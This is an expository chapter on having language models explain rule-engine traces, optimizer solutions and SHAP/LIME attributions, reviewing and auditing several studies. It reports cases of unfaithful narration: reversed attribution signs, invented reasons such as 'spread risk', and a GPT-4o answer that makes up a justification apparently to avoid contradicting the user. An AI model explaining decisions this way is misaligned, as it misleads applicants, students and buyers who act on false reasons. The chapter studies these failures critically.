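### GPT-4 and the CrossJustice system

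*Large Language Models and Explainable Law* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which the narrator had a trace of the decision it was explaining. The experiment used CrossJustice, a rule-based system that works out the rights that EU and national law give people suspected or accused of crimes. CrossJustice is written in Prolog, a logic programming language, and its traces consist of lines such as "person_document(mario, charge)". The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to rewrite these traces for laypeople.

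In their scenario, Mario faces criminal proceedings in Poland, does not understand Polish and has received a document charging him with a crime. An EU directive gives him the right to a translation of essential documents at the state's expense, and Polish law gives him a similar right. The researchers gave GPT-4 the trace for each law separately. They asked it to summarize the law, list Mario's rights and explain the reasons for them, using every Prolog term in the trace. They repeated the runs with the model's randomness at its minimum and judged the results on form, correctness and completeness.

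The explanation of Polish law met all three criteria, but the explanation of the directive met only the criterion for form. In the directive's trace, the charge counts as an essential document, so Mario has a right to its translation. GPT-4 wrote that he had "essential documents related to the charge" and left out the step that makes the charge essential. A reader could conclude that any document connected with the charge, such as a witness statement, counts as essential.

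The same Prolog line appeared in the Polish trace, where GPT-4 interpreted it correctly. Billi and colleagues found no apparent reason for the difference. Giving the model the full text of the laws did not help much, and no prompt reliably made it report every condition. They found it hardest to stop GPT-4 from guessing the meaning of legal terms based on everyday usage. Their prompt may have contributed, since it told the model to add any information it had on the source of law.

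The researchers then asked GPT-4 to compare the two laws. When they used a single prompt for the whole task, it tended to write "all documents" instead of specifying which documents needed translation. They got better results by having it explain each law first and then compare the explanations, although it still omitted some of the reasoning.

The published output contains another error, which the paper does not mention. Under the directive, the authorities may provide an oral translation instead of a written one if this does not make the proceedings unfair. GPT-4's explanation to Mario described this as a "right to oral translation", and its comparison presented it as an additional right that Polish law lacked, although it is an exception that lets the state provide less. Billi and colleagues judged that the comparison had kept the meaning of the legal terms, which suggests that even expert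 readers can easily miss a mistake in fluent text.

The paper's results for the directive do not support its conclusion that the method makes the system's reasoning accessible while preserving its legal validity. The paper covers one scenario, gives no error rates and reports no test with laypeople. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models would probably handle such a short trace much better.

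No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. *Rule2Text* (2025) tests how well language models explain logical rules, but not how well they explain decisions an engine has made with those rules. *Towards LLM-generated explanations for Component-based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025) comes closer. It asks language models to describe the input and output data of a question-answering system's components, and uses templates as a baseline. For the output data, however, it combines correctness and usefulness in one score, so usefulness could make up for inaccuracy.

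Companies already use this arrangement on a large scale. Intuit's TurboTax calculates customers' taxes with a rule-based engine and has Anthropic's model Claude explain the results. Anthropic's case study, *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers*, reports higher ratings for helpfulness and more completed tax returns. Intuit also says that "real-time accuracy checks" support the explanations. The case study does not report how often the explanations matched the calculations, and customers' ratings don't show this, because most customers can't tell whether an explanation is accurate.

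PolicyEngine, an open-source program that calculates taxes and benefits, gives Claude the full tree of intermediate calculations. According to *AI Enters the Picture*, a chapter of the online book *Society in Silico*, users can open the calculation behind an explanation, and the developers test explanations on known cases. The chapter does not give the test results.

### Explaining a trace without a language model

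Several recent systems still explain traces with stored wording, much as MYCIN did. *XAI-LAW* (2026) is a tool for modelling legal decisions in which authors attach descriptions to the rules. The program assembles these into an indented tree, where each line justifies the one above it. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) uses a trace to explain a loan refusal, working back from the decision to the applicant's excessive debt-to-income ratio.

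Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup (2024), in *FÆRDXEL*, encoded the whole of Danish traffic law in this way. Users click through the reasoning one step at a time, reading stiff but clear lines such as "defendant is a road user at 15:15". In a real case from the paper, a driver overtook a police officer where both a sign and road markings prohibited overtaking. The system shows all four proofs it found that she had broken the same provision. There are four because either the sign or the markings were enough, and there were two ways to establish that she was a road user. A narrator aiming for a short, readable paragraph might mention only the sign, and the driver might then think she could win by proving that a tree had hidden it.

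Stored wording can become outdated because, as Swartout pointed out, programmers can change a rule without changing the text that explains it. If Tomas's benefit office raised the savings limit to 18,000 and forgot the stored sentence, applicants would get the old figure every time. Programs that generate the sentence from the rule avoid this, but someone still has to write and maintain the templates.

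The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration has tried a method that leaves the final wording to its staff. *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (Zuurmond, Borg and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that loads the rules and the values from a decision into a graph database, which stores items and the connections between them. Users choose from a fixed set of questions. If a taxpayer wants to know why they owe interest, a member of the legal support staff selects the "why" question and sees the rule that applied, a link to the law, the conditions that were true and a diagram of how they fit together. The staff member then explains this to the taxpayer. Staff can make mistakes too, but they can consult the rule and the diagram and ask the taxpayer what is confusing.

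The Dutch method can answer "what" and "why" questions but not "why not" or "what if", because the database cannot recalculate a decision. This is a serious limitation for people like Tomas, who mostly want to know why they did not get the benefit and what would happen if their savings fell. MYCIN could answer some "why not" questions in the 1970s because it kept its failed rules and could search for others that might have applied.

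A language model will usually answer all of these questions, whether or not it can do so reliably. If Tomas asks what would happen with savings of 15,000 euros, it may apply the rules itself and give a decision that the engine never made. In PolicyEngine's design, the language model instead sends such questions to the calculation engine and explains the result.

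## Explaining an optimizer's solution

Unlike a rule engine, an optimizer leaves no readable trace, so someone has to work out the reasons for its solution afterwards.

### Three suppliers

Suppose a buyer needs at least 100 units of a part. Supplier A charges 10 euros a unit and can supply 60. Suppliers B and C each charge 12 euros and can supply 80. If a, b and c are the numbers of units bought from each, the problem is:

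> minimise 10a + 12b + 12c
> subject to a + b + c ≥ 100, a ≤ 60, b ≤ 80, c ≤ 80, and a, b, c ≥ 0

The quantity to minimise, here the total cost, is the *objective*, and the conditions below it are the *constraints*. A plan that satisfies every constraint is *feasible*. For example, buying 50 units each from A and B is feasible and costs 1,100 euros. A feasible plan is *optimal* if no other feasible plan costs less. The solver (the program that does the search) returns an optimal plan of 60 units from A, 40 from B and none from C, which costs 1,080 euros.

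Those numbers don't include the reasons for the plan. Tomas lost his benefit because one rule fired, but no single constraint made the solver buy 40 units from B. The plan is optimal because every other feasible plan costs at least as much. To explain any part of the plan, a narrator has to compare the plan with one that lacks that part. The buyer will probably ask for this kind of comparison anyway, using a *contrastive question* of the form "why this rather than that?"

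If the buyer asks why the order doesn't go entirely to A, the cheapest supplier, the answer is that A doesn't have enough capacity. One more unit from A would replace one from B and save the buyer 2 euros.

A language model might instead write that the plan divides the order "to spread risk". Many companies do this, so the buyer would have little reason to doubt the explanation. But it is false, because neither the constraints nor the objective includes risk. If A could supply 100 units, the solver's plan would order all of them from A.

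The buyer might also ask why the solver chose B over C. Excluding B leaves the cost at 1,080 euros, because C can supply the same 40 units at the same price. Nothing in the model explains the choice, so the solver may have returned B only because it came first in the file. A faithful narration would state that C was equally good, and the buyer could then choose between them.

Such ties also occur in large problems. *An Optimal Solution is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on power systems, gives the example of several plans for new power plants that meet future demand at equal cost. It suggests comparing tied solutions on matters the model leaves out, such as public opinion. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, go further and want explanations of ties to cite such criteria. That is good advice only if someone used the criteria to choose.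 Delivery time explains the choice of B if the buyer picked B for its faster delivery, but the narrator is inventing a reason if the solver picked B and the narrator brings up delivery time afterwards.

### Shadow prices

The 2 euros that an extra unit from A would save is the *shadow price* of A's capacity. A shadow price is the rate at which the best achievable objective changes as a constraint's limit moves. The shadow price of the buyer's demand is 12 euros, because a 101st unit would have to come from B or C. B's capacity has a shadow price of zero, since 40 of its 80 units are unused. Most solvers can report these values for linear problems that allow fractional quantities.

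Shadow prices also give a short proof that the plan is optimal. At 12 euros each, 100 units would cost 1,200 euros. Only A charges less, by 2 euros a unit, and it can supply at most 60 units, so no plan can save more than 120 euros or cost less than 1,080 euros, which is what this plan costs. The argument covers every alternative, and a narrator could give it to a buyer who asks whether a cheaper plan exists.

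A language model can easily misuse a shadow price by applying it to a large change. Suppose A offers to raise its capacity from 60 to 150. Multiplying the 90 extra units by the shadow price of 2 euros gives a saving of 180 euros, but the buyer needs only 40 more units from A and would save 80 euros.

Shadow prices also fail when quantities must be whole numbers. If B and C sold only in crates of 20, a 61st unit from A would save nothing, because the buyer would still need two crates. Once A could supply 80 units, the buyer could drop a whole crate and save 40 euros. *OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores et al., 2025) describes a dialogue system that recognises models with this restriction. It tells users that it cannot calculate a shadow price and suggests that they name a specific change, so that it can solve the problem again with that change.

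### Conflict sets

Now suppose the buyer needs 250 units. The three suppliers can deliver only 220 between them, so no feasible plan exists. The demand and the three capacity limits cannot all hold, but removing any one of these four constraints resolves the conflict. Such a set is called an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*, or conflict set. In a model with thousands of constraints, a conflict set may identify the few that make the problem infeasible.

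*ORPilot* (2026), a paper on using language models to build optimization models, gives an example of a plain-language explanation: weekly production capacity conflicts with minimum demand in week 3, so one of them must be relaxed. The paper states that no language-model tool in this field offers such explanations yet, but OptiChat already did.

A conflict set shows that something has to change but not what. *OptiRepair* (2026), which tests language models on repairing supply-chain models, points out that the same "infeasible" message can come from different errors in the data, each needing a different repair. Some changes are also impossible in practice. Chen and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that cannot reach 99 percent purity. Its managers can hardly improve the reaction, but they may be able to persuade customers to accept a less pure product.

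A problem can also have several conflict sets. If the buyer who needs 250 units has a budget of 2,000 euros, the demand conflicts with the budget too, since even at A's price the units would cost 2,500. A solver that returns one set might report only the conflict with the capacities. The buyer would then spend a week finding a fourth supplier before learning that the budget was also too small.

### From a question to a text

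Lera-Leri and colleagues use conflict sets to explain solutions that do exist. Their method, LLMxMIP, first turns the user's question into a constraint. If the user asks why something is missing from the plan, the constraint forces it in, and if the user asks why something is there, the constraint forbids it. The method adds this to the original constraints, along with a requirement that the new plan be at least as good as the optimal one. It then has the solver look for a conflict set. In the supplier example, there are three possible results:

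| Buyer's question | Added constraint | Conflict set | What the narrator can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not buy 70 units from A? | a = 70 | The added constraint and A's capacity | A cannot supply that many |
| Why not buy only 50 units from A? | a = 50 | The added constraint, the demand, and the requirement to cost no more than 1,080 | This is possible but costs more |
| Why buy from B? | b = 0 | None | A plan without B is just as good |

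The method relies on the solver having proved its plan optimal, which a solver that ran out of time may not have done.

The next step is to make the conflict set readable. An expert has already written a sentence for each type of constraint, such as "Subject u is compulsory", and the program fills in the names. The program then links two sentences if their constraints involve the same variable. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the result a graph of reasons. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o in their tests) receives the plan, the question, the sentences and the links, and writes the explanation.

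Their main example concerns a six-semester computing degree that begins in autumn. The optimal plan puts Programming Fundamentals in semester 2, and a student asks why it isn't in semester 4. Operating Systems Programming is compulsory and runs only in autumn, so the student must take it by semester 5. Before that, the student needs either Programming Techniques or Object Oriented Programming. Both run only in spring, so the student must take one of them by semester 4. Both also require Programming Fundamentals first, so semester 4 is too late for that course. The conflict set contains the student's request and eight of the degree's constraints.

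GPT-4o's explanation mentions all eight but contains a mistake, although Lera-Leri and colleagues call it free of mistakes. After naming Programming Techniques and Object Oriented Programming, it continues: "These subjects, in turn, need to be completed before taking Operating Systems Programming". The student needs to complete only one of them. Someone who believed this sentence might enrol in Object Oriented Programming, which is optional and not in the plan.

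When GPT-4o received the same constraints as a list without links, it mentioned only three of the eight. It also wrote that university rules "may restrict" when students can take some subjects, although the prompt specified which subjects and when.

The researchers also tried GPT-4o with only the plan and the degree data, asking why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3. The solver found no conflict set, because a plan with the course in semester 3 is just as good. GPT-4o still answered that "doing so would violate prerequisite timing for other subjects". The question implied that there was a reason, and the researchers attribute GPT-4o's answer to language models' reluctance to contradict users.

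### How well the method works

Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the graph of reasons on 130 questions about degree plans and project schedules. The degree plans came from a real 82-course programme at Western Sydney University. The project schedules came from a standard collection of test problems, in which activities share limited resources and the aim is to finish the project as early as possible.

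| | Degree plans, with graph | Degree plans, list only | Project schedules, with graph | Project schedules, list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons mentioned | 84% | 64% | 85% | 69% |
| Average length in words | 82 | 62 | 107 | 85 |
| Years of education needed to read the text (Gunning fog index) | 20.8 | 20.9 | 15.6 | 16.5 |

The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons, because GPT-4o could already cover them from the list. It helped most when there were five to ten reasons.

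The share of reasons mentioned matters more here than in most explanations. By definition, the constraints in a conflict set no longer conflict if one is removed. An explanation that omits a reason therefore doesn't rule out the student's alternative, unless the student can fill the gap. Students can easily fill in the rule that nobody takes the same course twice, but a student who doesn't know that Operating Systems Programming runs only in autumn can't guess it.

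The paper's summary also claims that the graph reduces errors, but the evaluation did not count them. An explanation that mentions every reason but turns an "or" into an "and" still gets full marks. The test also left out questions with no conflict set, so it doesn't show how often a plainly prompted model would deny that there was a tie. The semester 3 answer is a single example from a model that is now well out of date.

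The readability scores are poor for the intended readers, since a new undergraduate has had about 12 or 13 years of education, not 21. The index penalises long words, so course titles probably make the texts look harder than they are. The researchers plan a study with students but have not yet run one.

The method is usually fast enough for a conversation. Finding a conflict set took about a hundredth of a second for most degree plans. For project schedules the median was 3.3 seconds, compared with 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem, although some types of question took much longer. The solver, CPLEX, does not guarantee the smallest conflict set, but in earlier work it found the smallest in most cases. Setting up the method is a greater burden than running it, because an expert has to write the question types and sentences for every new application.

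LLMxMIP deliberately leaves out how much worse the user's alternative would be, because it considers numerical comparisons undesirable in explanations. This seems wrong for the buyer. Learning only that 50 units from A would "cost more" is not much use. The buyer may gladly pay an extra 20 euros to keep a second supplier interested, so knowing that this is the difference might settle the decision.

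### When the language model interprets the question

OptiChat calculates the difference between the optimizer's plan and an alternative the user asks about. If a user asks why the plan doesn't include a steam boiler or a furnace, it adds a constraint requiring at least one of them and solves the problem again. In the paper's example, this raises the cost from 0.673 million to 1.329 million dollars. In *Decision Information Meets Large Language Models*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2025) also explain solutions by changing the optimization model and comparing results, and they measure how much each question changes the model itself.

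Unlike LLMxMIP, OptiChat lets users ask "why not" questions in any form, and a language model writes the new constraint. Chen and colleagues tested this with 172 questions about 24 optimization models. Four language models answered 54 to 78 percent of the "why not" questions correctly. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 87 to 97 percent on every other type of question. Most of o3's errors were logical, such as a constraint that ran but did not express what the user had asked.

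In the supplier example, a buyer who asks "Why aren't we using C more?" could mean "more than B", which would cost nothing extra because B and C are interchangeable. The buyer could also mean "for most of the order". Ordering 51 units from C and 49 from A would cost 1,102 euros, 22 more than the optimal plan. Each answer is correct for one reading of the question, so a narrator should state which alternative the solver tried to help the buyer notice a misunderstanding.

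For the other types of question, OptiChat's language model selects from functions that experts wrote in advance. Without these functions, both models that Chen and colleagues retested failed every question about shadow prices. The researchers saw no case in which the language model misreported the result of a correct function call. They then scored these answers by the function call alone, so the accuracy figures don't measure the wording that users would read.

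In *OR-Space*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 20 language models explain an optimizer's results. They gave the language models the documents, data and code for 100 problems, along with the solver's logs, shadow prices and unused capacities, and asked questions about the results. GPT-5.4 came first with 86.5 points out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13.8. Skill at building an optimization model was almost unrelated to skill at explaining one (a correlation of 0.16). Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, revised 69 percent of the optimization models correctly but scored 32 on explanations. A company that chooses a language model for its ability to write optimization code may therefore get one that explains the results poorly.

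For these scores, a program checked each answer for specific names and numbers, and another language model judged the reasoning. Invented content lowered a score by at most 12 points, so an answer with a made-up reason could still score 88. The scores therefore don't measure how often the explanations were faithful.

### What would have to change

Supplier C has a different question from the buyer. It wants to know what price would win it an order, and "you were not part of the optimal solution" is no help. Kurtz and colleagues define three kinds of answer, each giving the smallest change that would achieve some result. Suppose C wants to sell 80 units:

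| Type of answer | What it promises | C's price | What C would actually sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative | Some plan with 80 units from C costs no more than today's 1,080 euros | 11 euros | 40 units, because A is still cheaper |
| Weak | At least one optimal plan has 80 units from C | 10 euros | 40 to 80 units, depending on which tied plan the solver returns |
| Strong | Every optimal plan has 80 units from C | Anything below 10 euros | 80 units |

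All three answers are correct, but a narrator could turn any of them into "cut your price to this and you will sell 80 units". That sentence is true only of the strong answer. If C lowers its price to 11 euros because of it, it will win B's 40 units and wonder what happened to the rest. (The relative answer could still be useful in a negotiation, since the buyer could agree to take 80 units at no extra cost.)

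The same thing happened when Kurtz and colleagues tried a simplified model for choosing cheap, nutritious food baskets, based on one that the UN's World Food Programme uses. A supplier who was selling nothing wanted to sell at least 100 grams of beans and 250 grams of rice. The relative answer was to cut the price of its wheat from 500 to 29, but the optimizer then bought only wheat from that supplier. The weak answer was to cut the price of its beans from 1,434 to 150 and its rice from 1,336 to 75. The optimizer still bought everything from the competitor, because the two suppliers' offers were now tied. Kurtz and colleagues found no strong answer within two hours.

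In the full model, relative answers took a fraction of a second to calculate. Weak answers took up to a minute when suppliers could change only their prices, and every calculation reached the one-hour limit when they could also change their products' nutrients. Strong answers were too numerically unstable to report. One probable cause is that, as the table shows, any price below 10 euros works for C, so there is no smallest sufficient cut for the solver to find. For large problems, Kurtz and colleagues recommend relative answers, which are the quickest to calculate but guarantee the supplier the least.

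Similar work exists on automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) looks for the smallest change to a problem that would give at least one plan, or every plan, a property the user wants. In its example, a driver at a coffee shop has to deliver meat and coffee but can't walk to the depot, where the truck is. If the driver starts at the depot instead, the deliveries become possible.

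They prove that finding such a change is often about as hard as finding a plan, which can itself be very hard. The smallest change to a model may also be impossible in reality. When a user wants the truck to go from the coffee shop to the butcher and no road leads that way, one of their solutions loosens the condition for driving so that the truck can make the trip without a road. A language model could easily present this as practical advice.

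*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey, describes another reason why people question a plan, which is that they understand the problem differently from the system. If A supplied 100 units last year, the buyer may assume it still can. The buyer then only needs to know that A's limit is now 60, and doesn't need a full comparison of costs. In this approach, which the survey calls model reconciliation, the system compares its own model with the user's and explains only the differences that matter. The original version assumed that the system already knew what the user believed. A solver's output doesn't include last year's order, so a narrator would have to ask the buyer what they expected.

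## Explaining a predictive model through feature attributions

A language model that explains a predictive model's decisions usually works from feature attributions, because a predictive model has no triggered rules or conflicting constraints to describe. A feature attribution is a signed number that measures how much one input, or feature, raised or lowered the score in a particular case. Engineers give the largest attributions to the language model to put into words.

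### From a prediction to a letter

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested this arrangement on past data, including German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications from the 1970s. In one case, a predictive model put the applicant's credit risk at 70 percent, above the 25 percent threshold the researchers set for refusing a loan. A program calculated the attributions and selected the three largest. The researchers gave the language model these three, the applicant's profile, comparisons with approved applicants, and a short explanation of what attributions mean. They asked it to explain in up to 250 words why the lender refused the loan and what the applicant should do next.

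The narrator, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote an explanation that matched the attributions. It wrote that the length of the loan, 48 months compared with about 18 for approved applicants, had counted most against the applicant, followed by a low checking account balance. It added that the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour.

Like any narration based on derived evidence, such a letter can be wrong because the attributions misdescribe the predictive model or because the text misdescribes the attributions, and these errors add up.

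### How SHAP and LIME calculate attributions

The most widely used method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It is based on a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction.

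Suppose Marta earns 70,000 euros a year and asks to borrow 40,000. A model uses these two figures to predict her risk of default. It puts the risk at 30 percent, and the lender refuses anyone at 25 percent or more. The average prediction is 20 percent, so SHAP has to divide a difference of 10 points between her loan and her income. It starts with nothing known about her and adds the features one at a time, in every possible order:

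| What is known about Marta | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Her loan amount | 50% |
| Her income | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

The loan amount adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, +25. Income takes off 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its attribution is −15. Together they make the 10 points that separate Marta from the average. For any number of features, the formula is:

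> φᵢ = Σ (|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), summed over every set S of features that excludes i

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φᵢ | The attribution of feature i |
| F, and \|F\| | The set of all features, and how many there are |
| S, and \|S\| | A set of features already known, and how many it contains |
| v(S) | The average prediction when only the features in S are known |
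| v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) | How much the prediction changes when feature i joins them |
| ! | Factorial: 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1 |
| The fraction | The share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i |

In a faithful narration, the size of the loan raised Marta's predicted risk and her income lowered it. The attributions don't support a promise that a smaller loan would cut that risk by 25 points. When only her income is known, the average prediction is 10 percent, 20 points below her score. The attributions also don't show what the model would predict for a loan of 30,000.

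Lundberg and Lee proved that only this formula has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof doesn't specify how to calculate v(S). Most models can't run with the income left blank, so the software fills in other applicants' incomes and averages the results. It commonly treats the features as unrelated, which can pair Marta's loan of 40,000 with a student's income of 6,000. Her attributions then depend partly on the model's predictions for applicants who don't exist. A model with 17 features has 131,072 possible sets of features, so the software often estimates the attributions from a sample of them.

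LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the other common method, makes many altered copies of Marta's application and runs the model on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as attributions. These estimate how the prediction responds to small changes near Marta's figures. If the model treats all incomes above 60,000 alike, LIME may give her income a weight close to zero, while SHAP still gives it −15. Both numbers are correct, but a narrator would write a different letter from each.

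### When attributions misdescribe the model

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared the two methods by replacing exact ages with age bands. Where this changed a prediction, the SHAP value for age tended to change with it (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76), but LIME's coefficient hardly did (about 0.10). This difference could come from the methods' different definitions or from noise, and the study could not separate the two. LIME relies on randomly altered copies of a case, and its results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

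SHAP's results also vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran the same SHAP calculation on one German Credit refusal, about which the model was highly confident, and the explanation changed substantially. It also found that measures based on the size of the attributions can look stable even when the top-ranked features change. This is a problem for a narrator that receives only the top three or four features. An applicant could get one letter citing the loan amount and another citing existing credit, although neither the model nor the application had changed.

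Even exact Shapley values can mislead. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for models whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The paper counts a feature as irrelevant if it appears in none of the minimal rules that guarantee the prediction. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in models that people use.

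In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng measured how far SHAP and LIME agree about which features matter to a credit-risk model. They used 32,581 loan applications to build and test a system that combines four tree-based models with a neural network. They then ranked its 17 features by average importance, using SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but in a different order. Kendall's tau for those eight was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few features, that could easily be chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh under SHAP. Some of the disagreement may come from the different numbers of applicants.

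The system averaged the two sets of scores and passed the top four features to the narrator. Pratama and Tseng later criticised their own design because averaging two conflicting rankings produces a third that neither method supports. The four largest SHAP values also made up only 72 percent of the total for a typical applicant, so a prompt with four features omits more than a quarter of the evidence.

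Directions varied even more than rankings. Income had its more common sign for only 53 of the 100 applicants, so knowing that income mattered reveals almost nothing about whether it raised or lowered the risk. This variation may be correct, because a high income may lower the risk of a small loan but count against someone who wants to borrow a great deal, and a good model should capture that. A narrator therefore can't work out the direction from general knowledge and has to take it from the individual applicant's attributions.

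Attributions can also hide what caused a feature's value. Past defaults ranked sixteenth out of 17 features, even though they matter a lot in lending. The model also receives the lender's own loan grade, which already reflects past defaults, so most of their effect is attributed to the grade. An applicant could read an accurate narration that a poor grade raised the risk, with no mention of the old default that lowered the grade.

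### A case in which the text reversed the evidence

Pratama and Tseng then audited one narration. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned 92,000 dollars a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model put the risk of default at 94 percent. These were the attributions and the narrator's claims:

| Factor | Effect according to the attributions | Effect according to the text |
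|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised the risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Venture loan | Lowered the risk (−0.072) | Raised the risk |
| Income | Lowered the risk (−0.057) | Raised the risk |
| Age | Lowered the risk (−0.009) | Raised the risk |

The letter reversed three factors and omitted the largest, whose attribution was nearly three times the next largest. The omitted factor, a loan equal to a year's income, is also the most obvious reason for concern. An applicant who trusted the letter might abandon the business plan or wait a few years, when the sensible step was to ask for less money.

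The paper describes the mistake as reversing three of the four factors the narrator received, but according to its own audit, age was not one of the four. The narrator received the applicant's age only in the profile, so it invented the effect of age instead of reversing one it had been given.

Pratama and Tseng suggest that the narrator's prior beliefs about credit, such as that venture loans are speculative, overrode the evidence. That fits its error about the venture loan but not the one about income, since the belief they mention there, that a high income is good, should have led it to the right answer. A simpler explanation is that the narrator was describing a high-risk applicant and presented every feature it mentioned as a reason for the high risk. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it listed the most important features across all applicants, including income, without indicating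 whether each had raised or lowered the risk.

The narrator was Phi-2, a 2023 Microsoft model that is very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. Pratama and Tseng also acknowledge that one case can't establish an error rate. But it shows that a prompt with signed attributions and clear instructions doesn't guarantee a faithful text.

### Error rates for five narrators

Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained a predictive model on each of four datasets:

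| Dataset | People | Unfavourable decision |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | No loan |
| Saudi HR | 1,174 private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia | No promotion |
| Student Performance | 649 secondary-school students in Portugal | Compulsory remedial classes |
| Law | 20,427 American law students | No place at law school |

The predictive models did not receive protected attributes such as gender, age, race or health. Some of the decisions are hypothetical. In the Saudi data, for example, the model predicts who will leave the company, and the researchers assumed the company would not promote those people. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each dataset, calculated SHAP values and had five language models explain each one.

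The researchers used another language model to extract the statements from each text, then scored the text on three measures. *Value accuracy* is the share of feature values that the text states correctly. *Sign accuracy* is the share of the top three features whose direction it gives correctly. *Rank accuracy* is the share of those three features that it ranks correctly by importance. If a letter told Marta that her income of 70,000 euros was the main reason for the refusal, the value would be right but the sign and rank would be wrong. The accuracy scores exclude features for which the text gives no value, direction or rank, so the researchers measured omissions separately.

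| Narrator | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Each letter covers three features, so 71.2 percent sign accuracy means almost one sign error per letter, and 98.6 percent means about one in every 24 letters. Even at the higher accuracy, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would send out around 400 reasons with the direction reversed. Newer models would probably do better, because none of the five was the latest when the researchers ran the test in October 2026. Omissions were less of a problem, since even the worst narrator mentioned 94 percent of the top three features.

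These figures measure only how well the text matches the SHAP values. The researchers chose not to assess whether the SHAP values describe the predictive model correctly, so the full error rate could be higher.

The measures also leave out much of what a letter contains. Claude's letter to the German applicant scored 100 percent on all three, but it said that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which is the narrator's own theory of why the balance matters. It then advised asking for a loan of around 18 months. SHAP values don't show whether a shorter loan would have changed the decision. None of the three measures checks this advice, though it may be the part of the letter that the applicant acts on.

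### Why the narrators made these mistakes

Most sign errors were what Van den Bulck and colleagues call plausible falsehoods, statements that sound reasonable but contradict the attributions. In 86 percent of sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with 51 to 59 percent of favourable features, and Claude did it with 3 percent.

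Some of these mistakes arose because the narrator described the effect a value would normally be expected to have, rather than the effect shown in the evidence. In the German Credit dataset, three values sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no known savings, and having a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time. A faithful letter has to tell the applicant that a critical credit history helped, which a careful human editor might also mistake for an error and change.

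The Saudi data contain a clearer example, in which having one to five years of work experience was favourable in every case but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39. It reasoned that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is a sensible belief about employees in general but contradicts the SHAP values.

Other mistakes arose because the narrator invented a reason to justify the decision. In a third of the student cases, all three top features pointed towards passing, but the student still had to take remedial classes. Ministral and Mistral Large described favourable features as problems, telling students who had never failed a class things like "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they "have had limited external offers"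 and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence.

The student cases may exaggerate how often narrators face this problem. To get enough unfavourable decisions, the researchers assigned remedial classes to any student whose predicted risk of failing was 10 percent or more. With such a low threshold, a student can do well on every important feature and still be assigned to them. A lender with a higher threshold might see fewer such cases.

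### How the errors fell on different groups

The narrator could make all of these mistakes without treating women or young people differently. The reversed experience feature affected these groups more because they more often had one to five years of experience: 53 percent of women compared with 26 percent of men, and 69 percent of employees aged 21 to 30 compared with 16 percent of older ones. As a result, GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature to 37 percent of women and 70 percent of men, and to 34 percent of younger employees and 67 percent of older ones.

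To check the cause, the researchers regenerated the texts with changed protected attributes. Relabelling young employees as older, with everything else unchanged, lowered accuracy only from 34 to 32 percent, so the narrator's output depended on experience rather than age.

Removing the protected attributes from the prompt therefore doesn't solve this problem and can make things worse. Without them, GPT-4o mini invented more feature values on the Saudi data, and its value accuracy for women fell from 96 to 84 percent. The paper doesn't explain why.

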